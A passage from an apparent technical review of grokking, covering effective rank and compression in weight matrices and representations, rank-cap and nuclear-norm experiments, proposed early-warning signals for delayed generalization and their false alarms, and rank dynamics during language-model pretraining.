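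On average, the second fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset came early or late in the run (the correlation between the two times was 0.99). Mehendale and Chopra defined this measure on the first 15 runs and then trained 15 more to check it. The average lag was 964 steps in the first group and 850 in the second.

Seven comparison runs memorized without grokking. Their effective rank fell by 15–23% between step 4,000 and the end of training, compared with about 60% in the runs that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which could account for part of the difference. The table therefore compares runs with the same weight decay at the same step, and gives the average number of directions that hold 99% of the matrix's squared singular values.

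| Runs with weight decay 1.0 | Step 5,000 | Step 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Already past their onset | none yet | 22 (21 runs) |
| Not yet at their onset | 74 (29 runs) | 67 (8 runs) |
| Never grokked | 75 (1 run) | 81 (1 run) |

Long training under weight decay was therefore not enough to make this matrix low-rank. It became low-rank around the time the runs grokked.

The second fall began about 1,900 steps before the onset on average. Test accuracy was around 34% when the fall began, and it had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs. About 37% of the fall took place before accuracy reached 95%. Compression therefore started after generalization had begun, but the timing alone cannot rule out that compression then helped raise accuracy further.

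Mehendale and Chopra tested which directions the network used by deleting the weakest ones in each matrix and counting how many had to stay to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values. The count was between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix, 3,000 steps before the onset, and fell to between 8 and 13 by the end of training. They call this narrowing subspace crystallization. For three of the four matrices, it was half complete 740 to 960 steps before the onset. The loss computed from the Fourier solution alone had fallen halfway even earlier, about 2,000 steps before the onset, so the general solution took shape before most of the surplus directions disappeared.

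They also studied a fully connected network with 128 hidden neurons, in which compression came later. The effective rank of its first layer stayed near its maximum until about 6,400 steps after the onset. Compression followed the onset in all 45 runs, which covered addition modulo 97, addition modulo 113, and multiplication modulo 97.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a similar order outside modular arithmetic, on nested parentheses and on SCAN, a task of translating short commands into sequences of actions. When the networks grokked, the largest singular value of a query matrix was only slightly above the second largest, and the gap kept growing long afterwards. The gap was small in runs without weight decay. The paper interprets the gap as a consequence of grokking on these tasks, but predicts that it opens before grokking in modular arithmetic.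 This prediction does not directly contradict Mehendale and Chopra's timing, because they used a different measure on a different matrix.

### Forcing low rank from the start

If low rank causes grokking, imposing it early should make grokking start earlier. Mehendale and Chopra imposed it by writing a weight matrix as a product, $W = AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, so the rank of $W$ cannot exceed $r$. Training then adjusts $A$ and $B$ instead of $W$, which changes how the network learns even when $r$ is large enough to impose no limit. The right control is therefore a full-rank product, which has the same side effect but does not limit the rank.

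The table shows the transformer results, with five runs per row for each matrix. The mean onset includes only the runs that grokked within 25,000 steps.

| Maximum rank | Hidden-layer input matrix: grokked | Mean onset | Embedding matrix: grokked | Mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
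| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution uses about 13 directions of the hidden-layer input matrix and 8 of the embedding matrix, so most of these caps are high enough to allow it. But caps of 32, 24 and 16 on the input matrix never made the mean onset earlier. Caps on the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. The other five grokked slightly faster on average than the control, but this average excludes the failures.

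With only five runs per cap, the exact pattern is uncertain. A cap of 24 on the embedding did less harm than a looser cap of 32, probably by chance. The embedding control also took 18,050 steps on average, so some of the failed runs might have grokked with more time. It is therefore unclear how much harm the caps did, but nothing in the results suggests that they helped.

For the fully connected network, whether the cap appears to speed up or slow down grokking depends on the control. The ordinary network grokked after about 12,480 steps, the full-rank product after 1,670, and the network with a cap of 32 after about 4,130. The cap therefore seems to make grokking three times faster than in the ordinary network, but it makes grokking about 2.5 times slower than in the full-rank product. Networks with a cap of 16 or less did not grok within 100,000 steps.

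Writing a matrix as a product can speed up training because it acts somewhat like momentum combined with an adaptive learning rate. Weight decay on $A$ and $B$ also penalizes the nuclear norm of $AB$. This penalty was negligible in the fully connected network but strong in the transformer, whose weight decay was 100 times higher. The penalty therefore already pushed the transformer's full-rank control towards low rank, yet the control grokked later than an ordinary transformer (14,100 steps against 10,500 for the input matrix). This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that low rank speeds up grokking, although the product changes learning in other ways.

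Mehendale and Chopra also applied a nuclear-norm penalty to the fully connected network's first layer. At step 11,500, before the onset, the effective rank was 79 with the penalty and 116 without it. The penalty delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Weaker penalties hardly changed the onset, and stronger ones prevented learning.

Differences between the two networks explain the apparent conflict with Notsawo and colleagues' result. Notsawo and colleagues used the penalty in place of weight decay, and their network depended on it to generalize promptly. Mehendale and Chopra's network grokked at the same step with no regularization. Its solution also used nearly all 128 directions of the first layer, so pressure towards low rank hindered it. For the same reason, the rank caps on this network are weaker evidence about compression than the caps on the transformer.

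### Two misleading signs of compression

Researchers often measure how compact a solution is by deleting the weakest directions of a weight matrix until test accuracy drops. In the fully connected network, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of test accuracy fell from about 110 around the onset to 65 at step 20,000. But the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122.

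The explanation is the margin, the gap between the output for the correct answer and the highest output for a wrong one. A deletion that brings these outputs 0.2 closer together changes the network's answer if they are 0.6 and 0.5, but not if they are 0.6 and 0.1. The median margin rose from 0.11 to 0.47 over this period, so the network could lose more directions without changing its answers, even though its outputs still depended on them. The transformer's compression is not an artefact of growing margins, because its output-based count fell too.

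The description lengths that DeMoss and colleagues measured could have a similar weakness, since larger margins may allow a network to be simplified more crudely for the same change in training loss. They also observed a fall in effective rank, which does not depend on margins.

A second artefact comes from the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Mehendale and Chopra used AdamW, which divides each adjustment by an estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradient plus a tiny constant, here $10^{-8}$. Late in the fully connected network's training, most gradients were so small that the constant made up most of the sum. AdamW then behaved like ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of $0.001/10^{-8}$, or 100,000. At this rate, the strongest directions of the first layer kept growing. The largest singular value roughly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while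 the weakest 63 directions stayed nearly the same size. The spectrum became less even, so the effective rank fell even though no directions disappeared.

To confirm this, Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with different constants. The effective rank started at 115.1. By step 100,000, it had fallen to 104.8 with the usual constant and to 94.7 with one ten times smaller. With a constant 100 times larger, it had risen to 117.8. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every run.

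Weight decay also limited this late fall. The effective rank dropped by 14.9% without weight decay and by 0.5% with a weight decay of 0.1. The onset barely moved, from 12,700 to 13,400 steps. The network therefore generalized perfectly whether or not the effective rank of its first layer fell.

### Weight size and the content of representations

Interventions on other properties have a much clearer effect on when networks grok. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the weight norm of a fully connected network constant by rescaling all its weights after every step, which does not directly impose a rank. Grokking took about 1,500 steps when they held the norm at 85% of the value measured when the network normally grokked addition modulo 59. It took 4,100 steps at 100% of that value, 13,400 at 115% and 27,900 at 130%.

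Larger weights also produce larger output scores. A follow-up paper, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), separated the effect of the norm from that of the scores' scale by dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss. Holding the norm 15% higher made grokking take 3.4 times as long. Restoring the scores to their original scale while keeping the norm high removed 83% of the added time for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. Truong attributes the delay to saturation, in which the network assigns such high probability to the correct answers for its training pairs that the loss does little to change its weights. With a squared-error loss, the norm had a smaller effect, which did not come from changes in the scores' scale.

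In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) intervened on representations instead, training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term. The term pulls together the representations of training pairs in the same group and pushes different groups apart. Howe grouped pairs by their sum in one version, by their difference in another, and at random in a third, with the same group sizes as in the sum version.

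| Groups in the extra loss term | Runs that grokked within 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random | 0 of 20 |

All three versions reward tight, well-separated clusters, so this geometry alone does not lead to generalization. It also matters whether the features of the general solution can produce the clusters. A network can compute both sums and differences from the same sines and cosines, but it can reproduce random groups only by memorizing them. The right groups sometimes helped a great deal, and the fastest run grokked at step 2,000, compared with 5,500 for the same starting weights without the extra term. But they made grokking less reliable overall. Howe did not measure dimension, so this is only an indirect test of representation compression.

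The geometry of representations can still affect when a model generalizes. Howe reports that Tiwari and colleagues made grokking up to 6.3 times faster by confining representations to the surface of a sphere. This result gives little support to the idea that low dimension causes generalization, because the surface of a sphere in 128-dimensional space still has 127 dimensions.

### Low rank, weight decay and circuit efficiency

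The rank caps are evidence against low rank causing grokking, but they do not test circuit efficiency. A network with a rank cap can still memorize in its remaining directions, and the cap need not make memorizing less efficient relative to the general solution. Varma and colleagues' results on ungrokking therefore hold whether or not low rank helps.

They acknowledge that their theory also doesn't explain why some networks grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent alone also tends to produce efficient circuits. Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected network grokked without weight decay, although it used a squared-error loss and the theory assumes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In their transformers, weight decay made a large difference, but it could have done so by shrinking the weights or the output scores, with low rank as a by-product.

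The caps also differ from the cleanup during grokking because they limit the number of directions from the start, before a general solution exists. Cleanup removes the memorized solution after the general one has formed, which should directly improve test accuracy and lower the rank at the same time. In this narrower sense, part of the compression may contribute to generalization. A direct test would delete the memorizing directions during the plateau and compare the effect with deleting the same number of random ones.

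There is less evidence about activations. A cap on the embedding matrix also limits the dimension of the embeddings, so the failed runs suggest that forcing early representations into few dimensions can hinder grokking. The hidden layer is harder to judge because a nonlinear function follows its input weights. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the hidden activations needed only about 17 of 512 directions to preserve 99% of test accuracy, but that count comes from the end of training and is sensitive to margins.

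## Predicting delayed generalization before it happens

The effective rank of weight matrices falls too late to give much warning of grokking, but other quantities change earlier. An early attempt to use one, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), used slow oscillations in the learning curve during the first few epochs to predict whether a network would grok if training continued. Later proposals involve tracking a signal throughout training and raising an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

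### What a forecast has to show

Researchers can compute a correlation after training using data from the whole run, but a forecast can use only the data available when it is made. It therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when to raise an alarm. The alarm must come before test accuracy rises and must not occur in the negative controls.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, turns these requirements into a scoring procedure. The predicted event is the first step at which performance crosses an absolute threshold. Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event, and an alarm after the event scores zero. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative controls in which the alarm goes off. Howe selects the alarm rule on one set of runs, allowing a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and then tests it unchanged on new runs.

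Networks trained on random labels are more informative negative controls than networks that have not grokked when training stops. Random labels give a network no rule to discover, so any alarm is false. An alarm in one of the other networks may be early rather than false, because the network might have grokked with more training.

Howe also shows why lead time matters as well as correlation. The experiment aimed to predict when each of 30 two-layer transformers, which differed only in random seed, would learn to copy repeated passages in an artificial language. Copying depends on an attention component that looks at the previous token, and this component forms first. The component's strength and the training loss ranked the runs equally well by when copying appeared (rank correlation 0.977 for both). But the median lead was 975 steps for the component and only 50 for the loss, so the loss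 mostly reflected a change already under way.

Howe then fixed the forecast at 825 to 1,125 steps after the component's alarm. Copying appeared in that window in all ten new runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The alarm did not go off in 15 runs designed so that copying could not develop. But when Howe changed the language so that looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn to copy. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms.

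A second candidate, a spectral probe for grokking that needed no labels, did much worse. It initially gave 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but in a confirmation test it raised alarms in new runs that never generalized. Howe found that it had largely been detecting the interventions used to change when networks grokked.

### Class separation

*ILDR*, published in April 2026, proposes a signal based on how well representations separate the classes. For a set $C$ of classes, the inter/intra-class distance ratio is

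$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean over pairs } c \ne c' \text{ of } \lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2}{\text{mean over } c \text{ of } \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert \phi(x_i) - \mu_c \rVert^2}$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the second-to-last layer's representation of a held-out input, $S_c$ is the set of inputs in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ is their mean. The ratio rises when classes move apart or contract. The alarm goes off when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold chosen on one run and then kept fixed.

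In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, with a mean of 950. Single runs on other tasks gave longer leads, up to 14,800 of 20,200 steps for composing permutations of five objects. The lead vanished with more training data. The alarm came 500 steps late when the network trained on 40% of the pairs, and it coincided with grokking at 50%. The paper's explanation is that representations reorganize and accuracy rises at nearly the same time when data are plentiful. A simpler explanation is that the rule cannot raise an alarm until it has its baseline from step 3,000, and these two networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100.

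Computing the ratio requires labelled held-out inputs, which are also enough to compute test accuracy. The ratio is therefore useful as a warning only if it comes earlier than a rise in test accuracy. A lead measured to 95% accuracy does not establish that, because test accuracy can start rising long before it reaches 95%. In five further runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, when guessing would give about 1%. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy averaged 16% some 3,000 steps before the onset. An alarm set at 10% test accuracy would usually have given more notice in those transformers than ILDR gave in its own experiments. It would also have gone off in at least two of the seven transformers that never grokked, since those two ended at 11% and 13%.

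The ILDR experiments included no runs designed never to generalize, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Raising the learning rate fivefold when the alarm fired brought the mean grokking step forward from 5,567 to 4,900, and cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to 16,267. But these settings affect grokking anyway, and the experiments included no runs with the same changes at other times for comparison.

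ILDR compares amounts of variance without counting the directions they occupy, so it does not measure dimension. Suppose the class means have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions, and the points within classes have a variance of 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. ILDR is then about 2, and the participation ratio over all inputs is 36. Cutting the variance within classes to a fifth raises ILDR to about 10 and lowers the participation ratio to 14. If the same total variance within classes were instead spread evenly over the ten directions of the class means, the same cut would raise ILDR just as much but leave the participation ratio at 10.

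### Curvature of the loss landscape

In February 2026, Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposed a signal based on the order of training steps. Take two small batches of training examples, A and B. If the slope of the loss were the same at all nearby settings of the weights, a step on A followed by a step on B would lead to the same weights as the reverse order. When the slope varies, the two orders can end in different places. The commutator defect measures how far apart they end:

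$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the weights after training on batches A and B in each order, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on those batches, and $\eta$ is the step size. The measurement uses training examples and their labels but no test data. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

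Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. Grokking occurred on four of the operations. In all 12 of those runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

Runs on the other two operations never generalized, yet their defect also grew to 30–50 times its early value, well past the tenfold mark. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The final defect was at least 513 times its early value in every run that grokked and at most 47 times in the others. But the two groups' curves overlap early in training, when a forecast would be useful. A threshold between 47 and 513 would avoid these false alarms but shorten the lead time.

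Xu's follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applied the same rule to nested parentheses and to SCAN, a task of translating commands into actions. On SCAN, the alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of 12 runs and never came in the twelfth.

The alarm comes long before grokking, but its timing is a poor predictor of when a network will grok. On nested parentheses with a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 in all three runs, while grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a run with an alarm at step 1,000 grokked at step 44,000, and one with an alarm at step 13,500 grokked at step 29,000.

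Both papers emphasize that lead time grows faster than the time to grokking. It scales roughly as the time to grokking raised to the power of 1.27 in modular arithmetic, 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on nested parentheses. Xu concludes that the signal is most useful in slow runs. However, the lead time of an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would also grow faster than the time to grokking. Its lead would be 1,000 steps for a network that grokked at step 2,000 and 19,000 steps for one that grokked at step 20,000.

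The follow-up also reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this refers to the fact that none of the controls grokked, not to how often the alarm went off in them.

### A periodicity signal and its false alarms

Another candidate signal is the concentration of neurons on single frequencies as the Fourier solution develops. The Fourier inverse participation ratio (IPR) averages this concentration over the neurons:

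$$\text{IPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_f \hat w_k(f)^4$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, and $\hat w_k(f)$ is the strength of frequency $f$ in neuron $k$'s weights, scaled so that the squared strengths sum to 1. A neuron tuned to one frequency scores 0.5, and unstructured weights score about 0.02–0.03. The calculation needs no labels or test data, but the researcher must already know that the solution is periodic.

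Mehendale and Chopra tested the IPR as a warning signal in their fully connected networks and transformers, using the embedding weights for the transformers. The alarm went off when the IPR rose more than three standard deviations above its mean over an initial baseline period. In every fully connected network that grokked, the alarm came before the onset of grokking, but it also went off in all five networks trained on random labels. In the transformers, the median lead was 7,625 steps with a 2,500-step baseline and 5,250 steps with a 5,000-step baseline. The alarm also went off in all seven transformer runs that never grokked, though only the alarms on random labels were certainly false.

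The lead in the fully connected networks was an artefact of the alarm rule, because the researchers' choice of baseline period in effect set its length. The IPR rose steadily from early in training, so the alarm nearly always came at the first measurement after the baseline period ended. Baselines of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps gave median leads of 10,000, 7,500 and 2,500 steps.

Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of signal, baseline and threshold on the fully connected networks. Only one gave early alarms in all 15 runs without a false alarm. It used the size of the gradient with a baseline of 5,000 steps, and its median lead was 2,500 steps. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, the same signal raised false alarms in all five random-label networks. With 10,000 steps, it was early in only three of 15 runs and still raised three false alarms. They treat the successful combination as exploratory,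 since one of 63 could succeed by chance.

### Signals that estimate dimension

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use a dimension measure directly. They take the entropy of the eigenvalue shares in the second-to-last layer and divide it by its largest possible value, $\ln d$, for a layer with $d$ activations. The result, $\tilde H$, lies between 0 and 1 and is effective rank on a logarithmic scale:

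$$\text{effective rank} = d^{\tilde H}$$

In one-layer transformers trained on three modular tasks, $\tilde H$ fell below 0.609 before test accuracy reached 99% in all ten seeds, on average 1,020 steps earlier. In a layer with 128 activations, 0.609 corresponds to an effective rank of about 19. The threshold was estimated from these experiments (95% confidence interval 0.595 to 0.624), and permutations of five objects required a different value, 0.655. An unknown number of the 1,020 steps may also have come after test accuracy had begun to rise.

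Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining until grokking. It predicted grokking 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95% interval of ±6,000 steps. Such a formula can estimate the timing only for networks that will eventually grok. In fully connected networks, the entropy collapsed without any grokking, so a collapse is not enough to predict that a network will generalize.

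They also mixed the representations during training, which prevented the entropy from collapsing and delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. The delay was 8,304 steps when they kept the weight norm on its usual course as well. This is some evidence that compressing representations helps networks generalize, though mixing could slow learning in other ways.

The log-alignment ratio (LAR) combines weights and activations. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, published in May, compute it for the readout matrix $W$, which receives a batch $X$ of representations with $n$ activations each:

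$$\text{LAR} = \log_n \frac{\lVert WX \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert \, \lVert X \rVert} = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\log_n \sum_i p_i q_i$$

The norms are root mean squares of the entries. The shares $p_i$ describe how the squared singular values of $W$ are distributed over its directions, and $q_i$ is the share of the squared activations along the same directions. If both are spread evenly over the same $k$ directions, the sum is $1/k$, which gives

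$$k = n^{2(1-\text{LAR})}$$

In general, this $k$ equals $1/\sum_i p_i q_i$. The participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, has the same form, but LAR multiplies a weight spectrum by an activation spectrum and does not centre the activations. For a layer of 128 activations, a LAR of 0.5 gives 128 directions and a LAR of 0.65 gives about 30.

Shehper and Vaswani trained two-layer transformers on 12 tasks with five seeds each. Eight tasks grokked, and LAR ended above 0.65 on these and at or below that value on the other four. They compared $k$ with the number of directions that hold 95% of the variance in the activations. The typical error was 2.7 directions at the end of training in networks that had grokked, 8.6 at the moment of grokking and 24.9 just after memorization. The formula is therefore least accurate just after memorization, when a forecast would need it. LAR also rose in the networks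 that never grokked. The paper sets no alarm threshold and reports no lead time for grokking.

Their second setting is ordinary overfitting in language models, where a network that has been generalizing starts to memorize. They trained ten models with 3 billion weights on 2 billion tokens each, drawn from data sets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens, so some models saw the same data many times. Five models overfitted. LAR declined slowly and then levelled off in the models trained on the two largest data sets, but fell faster in the overfitting models as validation loss neared its minimum. The difference in LAR between a model and the 100-billion-token run closely followed the generalization gap.

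LAR needs no validation data, but this comparison needs a second run that does not overfit. One model trained on 800 million tokens also showed a persistent decline, but it did not overfit before training ended. Shehper and Vaswani suggest that it was close to overfitting, but anyone monitoring the run would have had to decide whether to raise an alarm.

### What dimension adds

Lead times in the table run to the test accuracy in brackets, so they are not directly comparable.

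| Signal | What it measures | Labels or test data | Lead time (steps) | False alarms | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDR | Class separation in representations | Labelled test data | 950 on average (95%) | Not tested | Four-layer transformer |
| Commutator defect | Curvature of the loss | Training labels | 600–1,600 on modular tasks (90%) | Signal passed ten times its early value on both tasks that never grokked | 1.5 million weights |
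| Fourier IPR | Periodicity of weights | None | 5,250–7,625 in transformers with shorter baselines (95%) | 12 of 12 controls | One-layer transformer |
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient | Training labels | 2,500 with the best baseline (95%) | 0 of 5, but 3–5 of 5 with other baselines | Small fully connected network |
| Spectral entropy | Effective rank of representations | None | 1,020 on average (99%) | Also collapsed in networks that never grokked | Small transformer |
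| LAR | Concentration of readout weights and activations | None | None reported for grokking | No alarm rule | Two-layer transformer for grokking, 3 billion weights for overfitting |

Only spectral entropy measures dimension from representations alone. LAR becomes a dimension measure when weights and activations concentrate on the same directions. The Fourier IPR does not count directions in activation space, despite its name. Critical dimension might give an earlier warning than these measures because it starts to fall before the onset, but it needs labels, and the fall is so gradual that there is no obvious point at which to raise an alarm.

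The case for adding a dimension measure to forecasts of grokking is weak. When labelled test data are available, the measure would have to improve on an alarm set at a low test accuracy, and the reported lead times before 95% or 99% test accuracy do not show that it would. Spectral entropy needs no labels and little compute, but it also collapses in networks that never grok, so it is unreliable by itself. Howe's copying experiments suggest combining it with a second signal and testing the pair on runs that cannot generalize.

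The 3-billion-weight models provide better evidence that activations can provide information that the weights don't. The stable rank of the readout matrix did not distinguish overfitting models from the others. Its effective rank distinguished them clearly when the training algorithm was Muon, but only slightly when it was Adam. LAR distinguished them with both. With Adam, LAR's warning came entirely from the activations. Their share along the readout's strongest direction levelled off at about 4% in healthy runs and fell steadily in overfitting ones.

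## Dimension during the pretraining of language models

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Unlike a model trained on modular addition, it sees most passages only once, learns many patterns at different times, and never reaches a stage where it has fitted all its training data but fails on new data. There may therefore be no single switch from memorizing to generalizing for a dimension measure to detect.

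### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues computed RankMe (from eigenvalues) and alpha-ReQ at checkpoints of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo-2. The research group EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, and the study covered those with 160 million to 12 billion weights. It also covered the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

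Training loss fell almost steadily in these runs, but RankMe went through three phases. It first collapsed during warmup, while the learning rate was still rising. Models at this stage produce almost nothing but repeated text. After 1,000 steps, for example, OLMo-2 7B continued one prompt by repeating the word "dark". RankMe then rose two- to threefold in what the paper calls the entropy-seeking phase. In the compression-seeking phase, it fell again as variance concentrated along the strongest directions.

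The same order appeared across different numbers of sequences, sequence lengths and text collections. However, Li, Agrawal and colleagues used existing checkpoints, so they could not repeat the runs with other random seeds. The Pythia models were also trained on the same data in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independently trained models would be.

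*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found a similar expansion and compression when it estimated information instead of dimension. Its larger models first gained information about the output and then lost information about the input. Its model with 1 billion weights completed the expansion but did not approach the best possible compression. Models smaller than that do compress when measured by RankMe, so whether a small model has a compression phase depends partly on the measure.

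### Matching short phrases and answering trivia questions

To relate the phases to memorization, Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared Pythia with an ∞-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting n-grams (sequences of n tokens) in the training corpus. The model finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then counts which tokens follow it there. If that ending occurs 100 times and "mat" follows it 30 times, "mat" gets a probability of 0.3. The memorization score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that Pythia and the ∞-gram model assign to the answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

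In the five Pythia models with at least 1 billion weights, the memorization score rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the memorization score levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Li, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and learn to use longer contexts during compression.

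Despite its name, this score mostly measures how closely a model matches the statistics of short phrases. The ending that the ∞-gram model matched was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases, and it was longer than eight in only about 1%. These statistics also help to predict new text, so the score does not measure a failure to generalize. A model that matches them has learned something shallow but general, and a later decline in the score may only mean that the model has begun to use more of the context.

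TriviaQA is also an odd test of generalization, because a model that answers a trivia question without a reference text must have stored the relevant fact during training. Some of the gain during compression may therefore come from better recall of particular facts, which is close to the useful memorization of rare cases that Feldman describes.

### A toy model that compresses without generalizing

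Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse. One matrix turns each input into $d$ features, and a second turns the features into a score for each class. The classes stand for tokens, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, as in a language model. If the two matrices start out balanced, they share the same singular values, and each of these changes at the rate

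$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how much of the remaining prediction error lies along direction $i$. Frequent classes contribute most of the error at first, so the model learns them first. Directions that are already strong also grow faster than weak ones with the same $g_i$.

The effective rank stays the same if all singular values grow by the same factor, even though the stronger directions then grow faster in absolute terms. It falls only if the stronger directions have larger $g_i$.

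In the toy model, the frequent classes separate first, and the directions of the two matrices line up. The features then spread out as the model becomes more confident about the frequent classes, which raises the effective rank. Late in training, the rare classes separate, but there are too few dimensions to give each class its own. The model reuses existing directions, the strongest one grows fastest, and the effective rank falls.

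Compression in the toy model requires some classes to be more frequent than others and fewer features than classes. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues made the classes equally frequent, the effective rank kept rising after warmup. It also kept rising when they used three features for four classes, which is no real shortage because four points can be placed at equal distances from one another in three dimensions. The type of loss also matters, since with a squared-error loss the effective rank rose and soon levelled off.

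Language models meet all these conditions. A few tokens are extremely common, and the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, while a representation usually has a few hundred to several thousand activations. However, the toy model is linear, so its controls do not prove that a transformer needs the same conditions.

Compression in the toy model comes from optimization under a bottleneck and has nothing to do with generalization. The training inputs are all perpendicular to one another, and training does not change the features of a new input that is perpendicular to all of them. Nothing the model learns carries over to such an input, yet the features of the training inputs still compress. A language model's compression phase might likewise reflect token frequencies and layer width rather than a move away from memorization. One could test this by training a transformer on arbitrary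 labels with the same skewed frequencies as real tokens. If its representations also compressed, compression alone would not be evidence of generalization.

### What the strongest directions contain

Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether compression gathers useful content into a few directions, in which case those directions should be enough to answer questions. The researchers kept or removed the directions with the most variance and measured accuracy on SciQ, where guessing among four options gives 0.25.

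| Model | All directions | Only top 10 | Only top 50 | Without top 10 | Without top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

On SciQ, Pythia-1B did no better than guessing when restricted to the ten directions with the most variance, but it did almost as well as the intact model when the top 50 were removed. The information the model uses for SciQ is therefore mostly in the many directions with less variance. Li, Agrawal and colleagues take this as a reason to use measures such as RankMe, which depend on the whole spectrum.

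The result also makes a fall in RankMe harder to interpret, since growth in the strongest direction alone can lower it. If the model relies on the other directions for a task, as the table suggests for SciQ, the fall does not show whether the information needed for that task has changed. SciQ is only one test, and other tasks may depend more on the strongest directions.

Across the checkpoints of each run, RankMe and SciQ accuracy were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. But accuracy also improved during the expansion phase, when RankMe was rising, so the coefficient depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Two quantities that both drift over a long run will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

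### Effective rank in 108 small models

Comparing separate runs with different settings avoids the problem of shared drift. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding weights. They mainly studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the last representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their main results therefore concern the rank of that matrix in finished models, not changes in representations during training.

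Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss on text like their training data (rank correlation −0.70), but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million weights and a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Much of the correlation came from the training settings. Controlling for all of them shrank it to −0.13, which was not statistically significant. Effective rank added nothing to predictions based on model size, compute and the number of training tokens.

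The link may be stronger in larger models. Among those with 75 million weights, the correlation was still −0.48 after the same adjustment, but that estimate comes from only 18 models and controls for four or five variables.

For the representations themselves, the raw correlation had the opposite sign. A higher effective rank in the last layer went with a higher loss (+0.77). This correlation fell to −0.01 after a simple adjustment for model size and number of tokens, so it mostly reflected differences in those two factors and gives little support to the idea that compression is good.

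Several settings changed the rank by themselves:

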